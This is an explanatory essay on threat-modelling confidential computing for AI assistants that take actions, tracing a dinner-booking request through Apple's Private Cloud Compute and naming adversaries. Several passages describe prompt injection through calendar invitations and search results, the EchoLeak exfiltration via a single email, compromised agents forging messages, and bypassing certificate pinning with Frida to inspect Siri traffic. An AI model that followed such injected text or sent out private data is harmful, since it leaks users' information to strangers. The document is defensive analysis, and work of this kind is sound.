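# Threat Models for Confidential Computing in AI Assistants That Take Actions

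## How confidential computing protects data, and what changes when an assistant acts

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that keep data secret from whoever runs the computer that processes it. Processor makers developed it for customers who wanted to rent cloud machines without trusting the company that owned them. Providers of AI assistants now use it for a similar purpose. A capable language model usually runs on a server, and it needs the user's messages, calendar and documents to give a useful answer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles such requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot read them.

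Many assistants now send messages, book tables and call other companies' services. Each of these actions moves data out of the protected hardware, sometimes along with the authority to spend money or speak in the user's name. A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, against whom and on what assumptions. Writing one for an assistant that takes actions, or judging a vendor's published one, requires some knowledge of the hardware and of how a model's output turns into an action.

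### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Encryption routinely protects the first two. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program can only work on readable data. A server has to decrypt a message before a model can summarise it, and the message stays readable in memory while the model works.

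The infrastructure operator, who controls the servers, the host software and the data centre, is best placed to read data in memory. The host software includes the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into several virtual ones and can normally read the memory of all of them. Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, states that on standard computers, whoever controls the infrastructure controls everything that runs on it. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not change this.

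Bursell directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the usual definition of confidential computing as "the protection of data in use", achieved by running the computation inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The consortium requires hardware because an attacker who controls a lower layer of a computer can usually get around protections in the layers above it, and hardware is the lowest layer. "Attested" means that someone can remotely check what is running before sending it anything.

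### What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read or alter its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to give some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change it, or change the code that works on it. Outsiders include system administrators, the hypervisor and the owner of the building. Secrecy depends on protecting the code as well as the data, because an operator who could swap the program could install one that copies the data out.

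The processor first isolates the TEE by setting memory aside for it and blocking other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or writing that memory. It also disables debugging tools that would let an engineer pause the program and inspect it.

Isolation alone would leave the memory chips exposed, since the TEE shares them with the rest of the machine, so an encryption engine in the processor encrypts whatever the TEE stores there. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, the program operates on it, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back. The key stays in the hardware, where software cannot read it, so an administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext (encrypted data).

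The next step is measurement. The host, which the user has no reason to trust, copies the program into memory and hands it to the TEE. The hardware then computes a hash of what it received, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

Remote attestation includes that fingerprint in signed evidence of which hardware and software is running. A remote party, the verifier, checks this evidence before sending data. In the consortium's example, the verifier first sends a fresh challenge. The trusted hardware gathers its evidence, typically the measurement, processor model and firmware version, and signs it together with the challenge, using a key that the chip protects. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the challenge is the one it just sent (to rule out a replayed report), and that the measurement matches a value it already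 regards as good. These checks establish which program is running, but not whether it handles data safely, since a program written to post every prompt to a public website would still produce valid evidence.

The last step is the release of a key. As ANSSI points out, the program reaches the host unencrypted, so the host could read any secret packed inside it. Secrets therefore have to arrive later, from a key service outside the operator's control that releases them only after attestation succeeds. Alternatively, the TEE creates its own key and binds it to the signed report, so that a user's phone can open an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. Either way, the user's guarantee comes from checking the TEE before any personal data is sent to it.

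The user must still trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. In an ordinary cloud service, this includes the host's operating system and hypervisor. Confidential computing tries to remove those, leaving the chip and its firmware, which the manufacturer supplies, and the software inside the TEE. ANSSI warns that often less of the TEE software is the user's own than it appears, because cloud companies commonly insert their own start-up firmware. The attested boundary is the edge of the hardware and software that attestation covers, and the guarantee applies only inside it.

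### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they protect. A process enclave, such as Intel's SGX, protects part of one program. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers have to split their software in two to use it, and enclaves work poorly with specialised hardware such as graphics processors. A confidential virtual machine, which Intel offers through TDX and AMD through SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs in it without modification, but the trusted computing base is much larger.

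Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covered only the main processor would be of little use to them. A confidential GPU extends the protection to its own memory and computation, a feature NVIDIA has offered since its H100 generation. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), it works only together with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that all traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, is encrypted, and that the processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole attestation chain has passed verification.

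Confidential inference means running a model inside such an arrangement so that the operator can see neither the prompts nor the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares this, from the user's side, to an end-to-end encrypted channel with the model at the far end. The same hardware can also hide the model's weights from the company that hosts them, and a system may be built for either purpose alone.

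Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid ran models on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Well-configured confidential inference lost about 1 to 3% of throughput, while unadapted standard software lost 30 to 40%. Both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured only the slowdown, assuming that the protection works. Buyers seem willing to accept the slowdown. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

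### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Fully homomorphic encryption does not require trust in chip makers. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server performs additions and multiplications on the ciphertext without decrypting it, and only the user can decrypt the answer.

This is still far too slow for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that processing a prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, with Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only processing the prompt, before the first word of an answer is generated. Speeds are improving quickly, though. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366.4 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one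 H100.

Writing the answer takes longer than reading the prompt. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019, and kept the entire process encrypted on the server, including the choice of each next token. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each token after it took 544 seconds. At that rate, a fifty-token reply would take nearly nine hours.

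Even fast homomorphic encryption would leave two gaps. It does not by itself prove that the server ran the right computation, as the consortium notes, and a restaurant would still need to read a booking to act on it.

### What a threat model is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the standards body for the web, gives a more practical account in its draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026). The guide organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? Under the guide, designers can eliminate each threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it.

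A threat model usually covers assets, adversaries, assumptions and exclusions. For a service that summarises a user's email inside a TEE, the assets to protect are the emails and the summary. The adversaries are the parties who might go after them, such as an administrator at the data centre or another customer on the same machine. Assumptions are statements that must be true for the protection to work, for example that the chip maker's signing keys have not leaked. If an assumption turns out false, the guarantee fails even though every component worked as designed. Exclusions are threats that the designers have decided not to address. The guarantee never covered them, so a user who worries about one has to look for protection elsewhere.

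Confidential computing shows how much depends on what these lists contain. The consortium's stated goal is to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", though it concedes that a nation state may still find one worthwhile. Its threat model covers attacks by the host's software and simple physical attacks, such as plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes invasive laboratory work on the chip, tampering at the chip factory, and any attack that only shuts the service down.

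ANSSI examined the same technology and judged it much less favourably, concluding that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware, but still recommends enabling the technology as an additional layer of defence. The two bodies agree about most of the engineering but differ over how determined an adversary to plan for and whether making attacks harder is good enough. A claim such as "the operator cannot read your data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which operator and how hard that operator is assumed to try.

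### From answering to acting

A language model produces only text. A second program, the orchestrator, lets an assistant act. It collects the user's request and whatever else seems relevant, perhaps recent messages and a calendar, and gives all of it to the model as context. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is structured output that specifies an action for a program to take, such as a restaurant search with a city, a date and a party of six filled in. The orchestrator has the search run, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Forough and colleagues define an agentic system partly by how little humans intervene between these steps.

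In *The Future of Siri, or: Why Private Inference Isn't Private Enough*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) works through such a case, a business dinner for six. The assistant reads old messages to find out who is free and which guest has an allergy. It searches for a suitable restaurant with a table for six, then books the table, marks the calendar and writes to the guests. Confidential inference can protect the reading of messages from end to end. But the search reveals something about the party to an outside company, and the booking and invitations are meant to share information with other people.

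Two requests that start identically illustrate the difference. In each, a phone checks a TEE's attestation and sends the TEE the user's last fifty messages. In the first, the user wants a summary. The model writes one, and the TEE encrypts it and sends it to the phone. Throughout this process, the messages are readable only on the user's device and inside the attested boundary. If the attested code keeps no copy and the hardware's protections are not broken, the data is protected along the whole path.

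Now suppose the user asks the assistant to tell a colleague that he will be late. The model reads the same fifty messages and drafts a note, and the orchestrator hands the note to a mail service. This is a release, meaning that data has left the attested boundary for another party. Encryption may still protect the note in transit, but the colleague has to be able to read it, and from then on its secrecy depends on the colleague, the colleague's employer and any mail systems in between. If the model found a hospital appointment in the messages and gave it as the reason for the delay, the note would disclose a private fact to the office even though every chip, key and signature worked as designed.

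When the assistant sends a note to a colleague, it uses the user's authority as well as the user's data. It needs a credential that lets it act as the user, and the colleague will treat the note as the user's own words. A user can check a summary against the original messages, but a bad note has usually had its effect by the time anyone notices. Search results and replies also bring text by strangers into the same context as the user's private data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads to change what it does.

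Opinions differ on how much confidential computing helps with AI agents. Bursell calls it "a perfect fit". He argues that an agent carries cryptographic keys that let it approve actions, and that on an ordinary server, anyone who controls the machine could steal those keys and gain every power the user had delegated. Green accepts that confidential inference probably protects data from the company running the model, as promised, but he considers that company "a very small piece of any agentic system". He compares an assistant limited to inference to a human assistant locked in a windowless room, who is discreet but not very useful. Once the assistant can reach the outside world, the user's privacy depends on its judgement.

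The two positions are compatible because they concern different adversaries. Bursell considers a thief inside the data centre, while Green considers the people and companies who receive what an assistant sends or write what it reads. A TEE offers some defence against the thief, but it cannot control what a recipient does with data the assistant sent. Forough and colleagues make the related architectural point that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the others. Memory, tools and the connections between them may lie outside it even when the model is inside. They found no broadly established framework for protecting such an assistant end to end.

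Confidential computing is meant to guarantee that the operator cannot read the data, that the code running is the code the user checked, and that only that code can use the keys. Its designers framed these guarantees for data that stays inside the boundary, but an assistant that acts is useful largely because it sends some of that data out. Which guarantees still hold then, for which data, and until when?

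## Tracing one request through every machine that handles it

Which guarantees hold depends on the data and the machine it has reached, so a threat model starts with a data-flow diagram. The diagram has a box for every program or machine that handles the request and an arrow for every transfer between them. For an assistant that relies on confidential computing, each arrow should be labeled with the data it carries, who runs the receiving machine, and whether that machine is inside an attested boundary.

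Green's business dinner for six is a good test case because the assistant must read private data and act publicly. Apple's Siri AI is a good system to trace it through because Apple has described much of its design. Siri AI arrived with iOS 27, which was out by September 2026. A single request can involve the phone, Apple's data centres and Google's.

### Drawing the diagram

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a recorded talk, teaches app developers part of this exercise. Two engineers examine an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, with an assistant that organises tea parties. They list everything that goes into the model's prompt: the developer's instructions, the user's request, past orders, saved recipes, calendar events and a feed of friends' posts. They then mark as untrusted whatever an outsider could have written, including calendar events, since anyone can send the user an invitation.

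Finally, they list the actions the model can call and the harm each could do. Ordering tea spends money, posting to the public feed can leak private data, and deleting a photo may be irreversible. Even a brewing timer carries some risk, because the model writes its label. An attacker's instructions could end up in that label and reach the model again when the user next asks about timers.

This analysis shows where an attacker's text can enter and what damage it could do. It leaves out who can read the data along the way, which is the problem confidential computing addresses. One diagram should show both, because the same data flow often raises both concerns. For example, a calendar entry that the phone sends to a model inside a TEE may be private, and it may also contain a stranger's text that could mislead the model.

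A query and its result need separate arrows because they disclose different information. The query "restaurants without Sichuan pepper" reveals something about a guest to the search service, while the returned list contains only information about restaurants. The notes should name the actual fields, such as the time, party size and phone number, because a label like "booking data" doesn't show what the recipient learns. Servers that belong to one company but do different jobs need separate boxes, because attestation may cover one and not another. Any point the documentation does not settle should be marked "unknown".

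### The parts of Siri AI

Siri AI draws on a search index that the phone keeps. According to Apple's *Keynote* (2026), the phone builds this index from all of the user's content and adds new items almost immediately. Other companies' apps can contribute their content too. Siri can search the index by meaning as well as by keyword, so a question about who avoids spicy food might turn up a message that mentions only peppercorns.

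Siri acts through app intents, which Apple defines for developers as the functions an app performs, such as changing a timer. When a developer fits an intent to one of Apple's predefined templates, called schemas, the Siri model can call the intent as a tool. According to Apple's brief definitions, the app toolbox identifies the features across apps that could serve a request, and the system orchestrator coordinates everything.

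Apple lists five models in its third generation of foundation models, which it built in collaboration with Google, and they run in three places. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, and the larger has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. When Apple announced the larger one in June 2026, the only iPhones that could run it were the iPhone Air and the 17 Pro models. Two more, a general model called AFM 3 Cloud and an image model, run on Apple's own chips in data centres. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, and Apple uses it for "agentic tool use and complex reasoning".

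The dinner request is a task of that kind, so at least some of it probably goes to a Google data centre. Press coverage is unreliable on such details. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as custom-built for Apple hardware, which contradicts Apple's account. A reader relying on that article would wrongly place this part of the processing in an Apple data centre.

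The orchestrator's location is harder to establish. In its press release on Siri AI, Apple (2026) states that the orchestrator uses the index and the toolbox, "which work entirely on device". Read strictly, that phrase covers only the index and the toolbox, but other evidence suggests that the orchestrator also runs on the phone. Apple presents it to developers as one of its core operating system technologies. Apple's September 2026 privacy notice for Apple Intelligence describes a system that identifies the data a model needs, sends a request to the cloud when the device lacks the power to handle it, and gets the result back on the device. A program that did this from a data centre would need the user's index there, and the index stays on the phone. The orchestrator therefore most plausibly runs on the device, though this is still an inference.

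### Private Cloud Compute and its extension to Google Cloud

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the system that runs Apple's server models. Apple introduced it in 2024, on servers with its own chips, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement of the Google extension, lists the same five core requirements as before:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
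- Enforceable guarantees means that the system's design has to enforce the protections, so that they do not rest on a company policy.
- No privileged runtime access means that no administrator has a special way in, even to repair a fault.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot single out one user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency means that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it.

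All five requirements concern what happens on PCC's own machines, so an assistant that takes actions can meet all of them while its output does harm elsewhere. Non-targetability, for example, stops an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. But an attacker who wants that person's data could instead send them a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, which requires no access to PCC.

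Before June 2026, PCC ran only in Apple's data centres. The extension to Google's data centres uses confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Google Cloud describes Titan as the hardware root of trust, the component that attests to the integrity of the start-up process and the platform. Google owns the buildings and the machines, while Apple controls the PCC software. Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and a phone checks for this approval through attestation before it sends a request.

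Apple puts the host software back into the trusted computing base instead of relying on the chips alone to keep Google out. Every component, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, must behave correctly, and Apple applies the transparency and no-access requirements to all of them. More code has to be correct as a result, but researchers should be able to examine the operator's layer too, rather than assume the processor keeps it out. Apple cites side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, as one reason not to trust the hardware alone.

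Other measures address tampering and bugs. Apple records all Google hardware in the PCC fleet in an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Components that could leak user data if compromised need attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. Each request's network data first goes to its own process, and the shared inference software restarts frequently. The attested keys are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

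These measures did not all apply from the start. Apple said in June that the Google deployment would move gradually towards the full set of protections during the summer preview, but its short announcement did not include a date by which all of them would be active. Apple also promised to update the PCC Security Guide, its detailed technical description, later in the year. That update does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the June announcement remains the main written account of how the Google servers work.

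Code inside the boundary can also have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw in PCC, CVE-2026-20685, which earned its finder a $150,000 award. In a path traversal, an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. A server with such a flaw could still pass attestation, because the flawed program is the one the phone checks for.

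### The dinner, step by step

The table traces the dinner request through Siri AI, assuming that the orchestrator runs on the phone and that AFM 3 Cloud Pro does the planning.

| Step | Data present | Who runs the machine | Inside an attested boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who is free and what they eat | Messages, calendar, contacts, notes | The user (the phone) | No, the user trusts the phone directly |
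| Plan the dinner | The request and the excerpts that the phone selected | Google runs the hardware, Apple controls the software | Yes |
| Search for restaurants | The query, possibly with a location | Apple's search service | Apple makes no such claim |
| Choose one | The search results, together with the earlier excerpts | Google runs the hardware, Apple controls the software | Yes |
| Book the table | Name, contact details, time, party size, special requests | The booking company and the restaurant | No |
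| Tell the guests | Place, time, guest list, wording of the invitation | Mail, message and calendar providers, then the guests | No |

Users have to trust their own phones, because nobody attests the phone to them. The phone holds more private data than any other machine on the path, so malware on it would defeat the system's protections however secure the servers are.

Even the reading step may involve other machines. Apple tells developers whose apps keep their data on servers that Siri can retrieve items by querying the app directly. If a guest mentioned the allergy in a workplace chat app that keeps its messages on a server, looking up the message could send a query to the company that runs the app. That company already has the message, but it would also learn that the user was looking for it, and when.

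For the planning step, Apple promises that PCC neither stores the content nor makes it accessible to Apple. Apple may still collect the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and the time taken. According to the notice, this information is not linked to the user's account. A diagram should show this information as a separate arrow to Apple, since it leaves the boundary even though the content does not.

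Booking depends on what the restaurant app supports. An app intent is part of an installed app, so the phone runs it, even if a model in a Google data centre chose it. In a question-and-answer session, engineers from Apple (2026) explained that an app must adopt one of Apple's schemas to work with Siri AI. For shopping or food ordering, they suggested a general search schema, which lets Siri open the app at the relevant search so the user can continue the order there.

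If a booking app used the same route, the user would complete the final step and would see the time, the party size and any note about allergies before the app sent them. If the app instead offered an intent that completed the booking, the model would fill in those fields, though Apple's system can ask the user to confirm risky actions first. Either way, the app sends the details to the booking company and the restaurant, which handle them under their own terms.

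The invitations disclose the data that the guests need, along with anything else the model included. The Siri app also keeps past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices through iCloud, so a copy of the whole exchange about the dinner remains even though the server is stateless.

### Whether the cloud model can reach the internet

Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), a summary of the June announcements, states that Siri can "go out to the web" for up-to-date information, and the September privacy notice adds that Apple Intelligence does this through a service called Search. Neither document specifies whether the phone or the PCC server sends the request, so Apple's published account doesn't establish whether the cloud model can access the internet.

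When Siri needs web knowledge, the request "or a subset of it may be sent to Apple and may be stored", according to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, a notice dated October 2026. Apple uses these queries to improve its search results, including by fine-tuning its search models, and may process them with outside service providers. It does not link them to the user's Apple Account. This helps protect privacy when the query is "table for six near the station on Thursday", but much less if the model includes the guests' names and employer, because the text itself would then identify people.

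The search therefore releases data to Apple, whichever machine makes the call. Apple's public assurances are easy to misread on this point. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* reports that software chief Craig Federighi said at a media event in June that users' requests are never stored and never accessible to anyone. This matches Apple's description of PCC, but the October notice allows Apple to store what Siri sends to Search.

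Apple offers stronger protection for some lookups. Visual Intelligence, which identifies things in a picture, can combine PCC with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a device fetch a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it requested. Apple says it does not learn what is in the image. It makes no such statement about Siri's web searches, so anyone diagramming the request should assume that Apple can read them.

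Although the query reaches Apple in both cases, where the call originates matters for security. If only the phone can make outside connections, every outgoing query passes through a program on the user's device that could record or block it. If a PCC server had its own route to the internet, a misled model or an attacker who had compromised the server could send data out without the phone detecting it. A vendor could settle which case applies by stating which connections its inference servers can open. For PCC, that statement would be a valuable addition to the Security Guide.

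### Moving the orchestrator to the cloud

Many assistants run their orchestrator in a data centre, which lets them continue a task while the user's phone is off. For the dinner request, the server needs access to the user's mail, calendar and booking accounts, so it has to hold credentials that would otherwise stay on the phone. It also needs outgoing connections to each service. The phone sends one instruction at the start and receives a report at the end, and it may never handle the individual tool calls.

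The boundary depends on which programs share a TEE with the model. If the provider protects only the model, the orchestrator runs on an ordinary server and the operator can read almost everything. The orchestrator builds the prompt and receives the answer, so the messages, the allergy and the guest list all pass through it in plaintext. Confidential inference then adds very little protection against that operator, even if the TEE hardware is sound.

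If the provider puts the orchestrator inside a TEE as well, the operator can no longer see what it processes. The attested code then has to include the orchestrator and the software that connects it to each outside service, and a flaw in any of this code could expose credentials as well as text. Users also have to trust the provider's code to act properly without their supervision.

Keeping the orchestrator on the phone has drawbacks too. Suppose the dinner takes four tool calls in sequence: search the messages, search the web, make the booking and invite the guests. The model then runs five times, once at the start and once after each result. If each run counts as a separate request and PCC keeps nothing in between, the phone has to send the growing context again every time, possibly to five different servers. Each transfer is encrypted and each server attested, but the allergy would cross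 the network more often than with a cloud orchestrator, which could hold it in protected memory until the task was finished. The advantage of using the phone is that the credentials stay there and every tool call comes back to it before being carried out.

App developers can also move the boundary. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets an app run its own assistant, with the app as the orchestrator. According to Apple, changing one line of code switches such an app from the on-device model to a server model on PCC, and developers can also connect models from companies such as Google and Anthropic. In Apple's example, a travel app plans offline with the on-device model, uses a server model for harder work such as rebooking hotels, and shares context between the two. A user would see the same app whether their private data stayed on the phone, went to an attested server or went to another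 company. Each app needs its own trace, and a new one after any update that changes the model.

### AppleStorm: when the trace was wrong

*AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), an investigation of the older Siri, shows how a plausible map can miss a whole group of servers. Magid examined the traffic that Siri sent from a Mac with Apple Intelligence switched on. He works for Lumia Security, which sells tools for monitoring AI traffic and so has a commercial interest in such findings. However, anyone with the right skills can use the same method, which the study describes in some detail.

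Magid routed the Mac's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that intercepts and decrypts traffic between a computer and the internet. It couldn't at first decrypt some of Siri's connections because they use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates that Apple has specified in advance. Magid disabled that check inside Siri's process with Frida, a tool for altering programs while they run. He then gave Siri simple requests and decoded what it sent.

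Asking for the time produced no network traffic. Asking about the weather sent data to two groups of Apple servers, one for dictation and one for search, neither of which belongs to PCC. The search request included precise coordinates, which matched the café where Magid was working, and a list of the weather apps on the machine, including a Windows app inside a virtual machine. Magid also found the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion among the audio metadata, and the names of apps that were open.

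The most serious finding was that when Magid asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, Siri's servers received the text and the recipient's phone number. This continued after he had barred Siri from learning from WhatsApp. The message still went out when he blocked the connection to those servers, which strongly suggests that Siri did not need to share this data with them to send it. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption still protected the message on its way to the recipient, but Siri had separately sent a copy to Apple.

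Lumia reported the problem to Apple in February 2025. By Magid's account, Apple acknowledged it in March and said it would work towards a fix. In July, Apple instead said that this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence and attributed it to third-party services' use of SiriKit, the older system for connecting apps to Siri. Magid then found the same behaviour with iMessage, which is Apple's own service, and with a test app he had built from Apple's documentation, which makes it hard to blame WhatsApp. Apple also confirmed that the Siri servers were not part of PCC.

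The test shows what left one Mac, but not what Apple did with the data afterwards. Apple discloses much of this in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Under the February 2026 version, which predates the new Siri, Siri may send Apple contact names, the names of installed apps and the device's location, and Apple may keep transcripts of requests for up to two years. A dictated WhatsApp message is part of the request, so its text would presumably count as transcript, which few people sending one would expect.

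Magid tested sending a message, while Apple's reassurances at the time were about reading messages. Apple (2025) gave reading unread messages aloud as an example of something Siri does on the device, and heise online's *Siri class action lawsuit* reports that Apple also said the message content does not go to its servers because the request does not require it. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who assumed Apple's statement applied to messages in general would have left an arrow off the diagram.

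For the new Siri, Apple now states that its foundation models run only on the device and on PCC, and that the index and the toolbox work on the device. Web searches still go to Apple and may still be stored. Users have fewer clues than before about which system is at work, because Siri and the phone's Spotlight search now look the same (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*).

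Users can turn on and export a log called the Apple Intelligence Report. Apple says it lists requests sent to PCC and to extensions such as ChatGPT. Apple's description does not mention web searches or Siri's other servers, so an empty report would not prove that no data had left the phone.

Apple's statements about the models do not establish whether the older servers still receive a copy of a message sent through Siri in iOS 27. The models could run exactly where Apple says while another part of Siri sends the text elsewhere, much as it did in 2025. Repeating Magid's WhatsApp and iMessage tests on the new system would answer the question directly. A diagram based only on Apple's documents should include an arrow from the phone to those servers, marked "unknown".

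## Naming the adversaries and what the hardware stops each from doing

A data-flow diagram shows where the details of the dinner go, but not who might misuse them. An engineer at the data centre might exploit the restaurant search, as might the company that runs the search service or a stranger who has planted text in the results. A TEE hinders only the engineer, so a threat model has to name each adversary and state what the hardware does about it.

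### Four classes of adversary

In a May 2026 survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Forough and colleagues sort adversaries into four classes by how much of the system each controls.

An external attacker controls no privileged software but can write text that the assistant will read, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, and can watch what the assistant visibly does. This may be enough to steal data. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

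A compromised co-tenant controls another workload on the same physical machine. It cannot control the hypervisor, but it can look for traces that the user's workload leaves in shared hardware, such as the timing of memory accesses. A flaw called LeftoverLocals, for example, let an attacker reconstruct another customer's whole conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory.

Confidential computing exists mainly to defeat a malicious infrastructure operator. Without a TEE, this operator could read the dinner messages, copy the credentials for the booking account or change the time on an invitation.

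A compromised agent is an attacker-controlled AI agent that works with the user's own. Suppose a guest's scheduling assistant negotiates the date with the host's. An attacker who controls the guest's assistant could supply false information, forge messages or replay old ones.

The table sets out what confidential computing does about each adversary, according to the survey.

| Adversary | Guaranteed | Guaranteed in part | Not guaranteed |
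|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Secrecy of data that stays inside the attested boundary | Confinement of the assistant's context against theft through the infrastructure | That the model ignores malicious text or refuses a harmful plan |
| Compromised co-tenant | Nothing in full | Protection from direct reading of memory, with stronger isolation than an ordinary virtual machine | Protection from timing and other side channels, or secrecy of metadata |
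| Malicious infrastructure operator | Secrecy of prompts, model and memory inside the TEE, and unaltered execution of the measured code | Unaltered tool calls, authentic messages, and knowledge of where results came from and how recent they are | Availability, truthful outside services, protection from the return of an old saved state, or any protection after release |
| Compromised agent | Identity, an authenticated channel and protected shared memory, if both agents attest to each other | A record of where results came from | That an authenticated agent is honest, or that trust in one agent extends to the next |

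The survey lists these adversaries in order of increasing strength, but the hardware's protection does not steadily rise or fall in that order. The external attacker has the least access to the machine, yet the hardware does very little against this attacker's main method, getting the model to read malicious text, because the TEE still runs the model normally afterward. Technical privilege is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an adversary is to an assistant that takes actions.

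### Security goals for actions

The survey defines nine security goals. Several cover the secrecy of the user's inputs, the model and the assistant's memory. Execution integrity, tool-call integrity, provenance and freshness matter most when a model's output triggers an action.

Execution integrity means that the running code and its state are the ones the user's device was set up to trust. This prevents an operator from patching the orchestrator to copy every invitation to a second address.

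Tool-call integrity means that nobody who controls the infrastructure can alter a tool call or its parameters, and that calls go out only under the intended policy. If the model outputs a call to book a table for six on Thursday, the booking program receives that call unchanged. But if hidden text in an invitation causes the model to request a different restaurant, that call also arrives unchanged. Only a well-written policy, which is ordinary software, could block it.

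Provenance covers where a message, a tool's output or a delegated result came from, and which attested components influenced it. It lets the orchestrator distinguish a reply sent by the restaurant's booking service from text on a web page, but it does not establish that the reply is true.

Freshness means that attestation evidence, delegated permissions and results are recent. Without it, someone could replay last week's "table available" response, or reuse an old approval to make the same booking twice.

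Existing systems meet these goals unevenly. Of seven representative systems that Forough and colleagues compared, two directly addressed execution integrity, two addressed tool-call integrity and two addressed provenance. Four partly addressed freshness, but none addressed it directly. Omega, a platform that lets an agent use a tool only after attestation succeeds, came closest, directly addressing both kinds of integrity and partly addressing provenance and freshness. Forough and colleagues credited systems for having a suitable mechanism, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the mechanism withstands attack.

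A system could meet all four goals and still send the colleague a note that blames a hospital appointment for the delay, because the goals cover interference with the assistant, not its poor judgement.

### The designer, the stranger and the government

None of the four classes covers the company that designs the assistant. The survey's guarantees depend on four assumptions: the TEE hardware works as specified, standard cryptography holds, the verifier checks attestation properly, and the attested code is code the user means to trust. If the designer writes code that serves interests other than the user's, the last assumption is false even though the designer hasn't attacked anything.

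This designer is the first adversary in Green's essay on Siri, published on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. If the assistant needs to find a restaurant and can use a more capable public model to search, an efficient design would send that model thirty facts about the guests and the purpose of the meeting, along with a request for a suitable place. An outside company would then receive all thirty facts, even if private inference worked perfectly. Green thinks companies have a strong incentive to build assistants this way, because private conversations are valuable for advertising and are mostly out of their reach today. A company that designed the assistant and ran the search engine could learn from messages the user had forgotten years ago.

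Green offers no evidence that any company does this. Siri has part of the structure he describes, since Apple designs the assistant and runs the search service that may store its queries. But Apple's stated uses of those queries are far more limited than building advertising profiles.

The second adversary is the stranger who writes to the assistant. Green borrows the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. An assistant with all three is exposed to prompt injection however well its TEE works. An assistant that plans dinners can hardly avoid having all three, because it reads the host's messages, reads search results and sends invitations.

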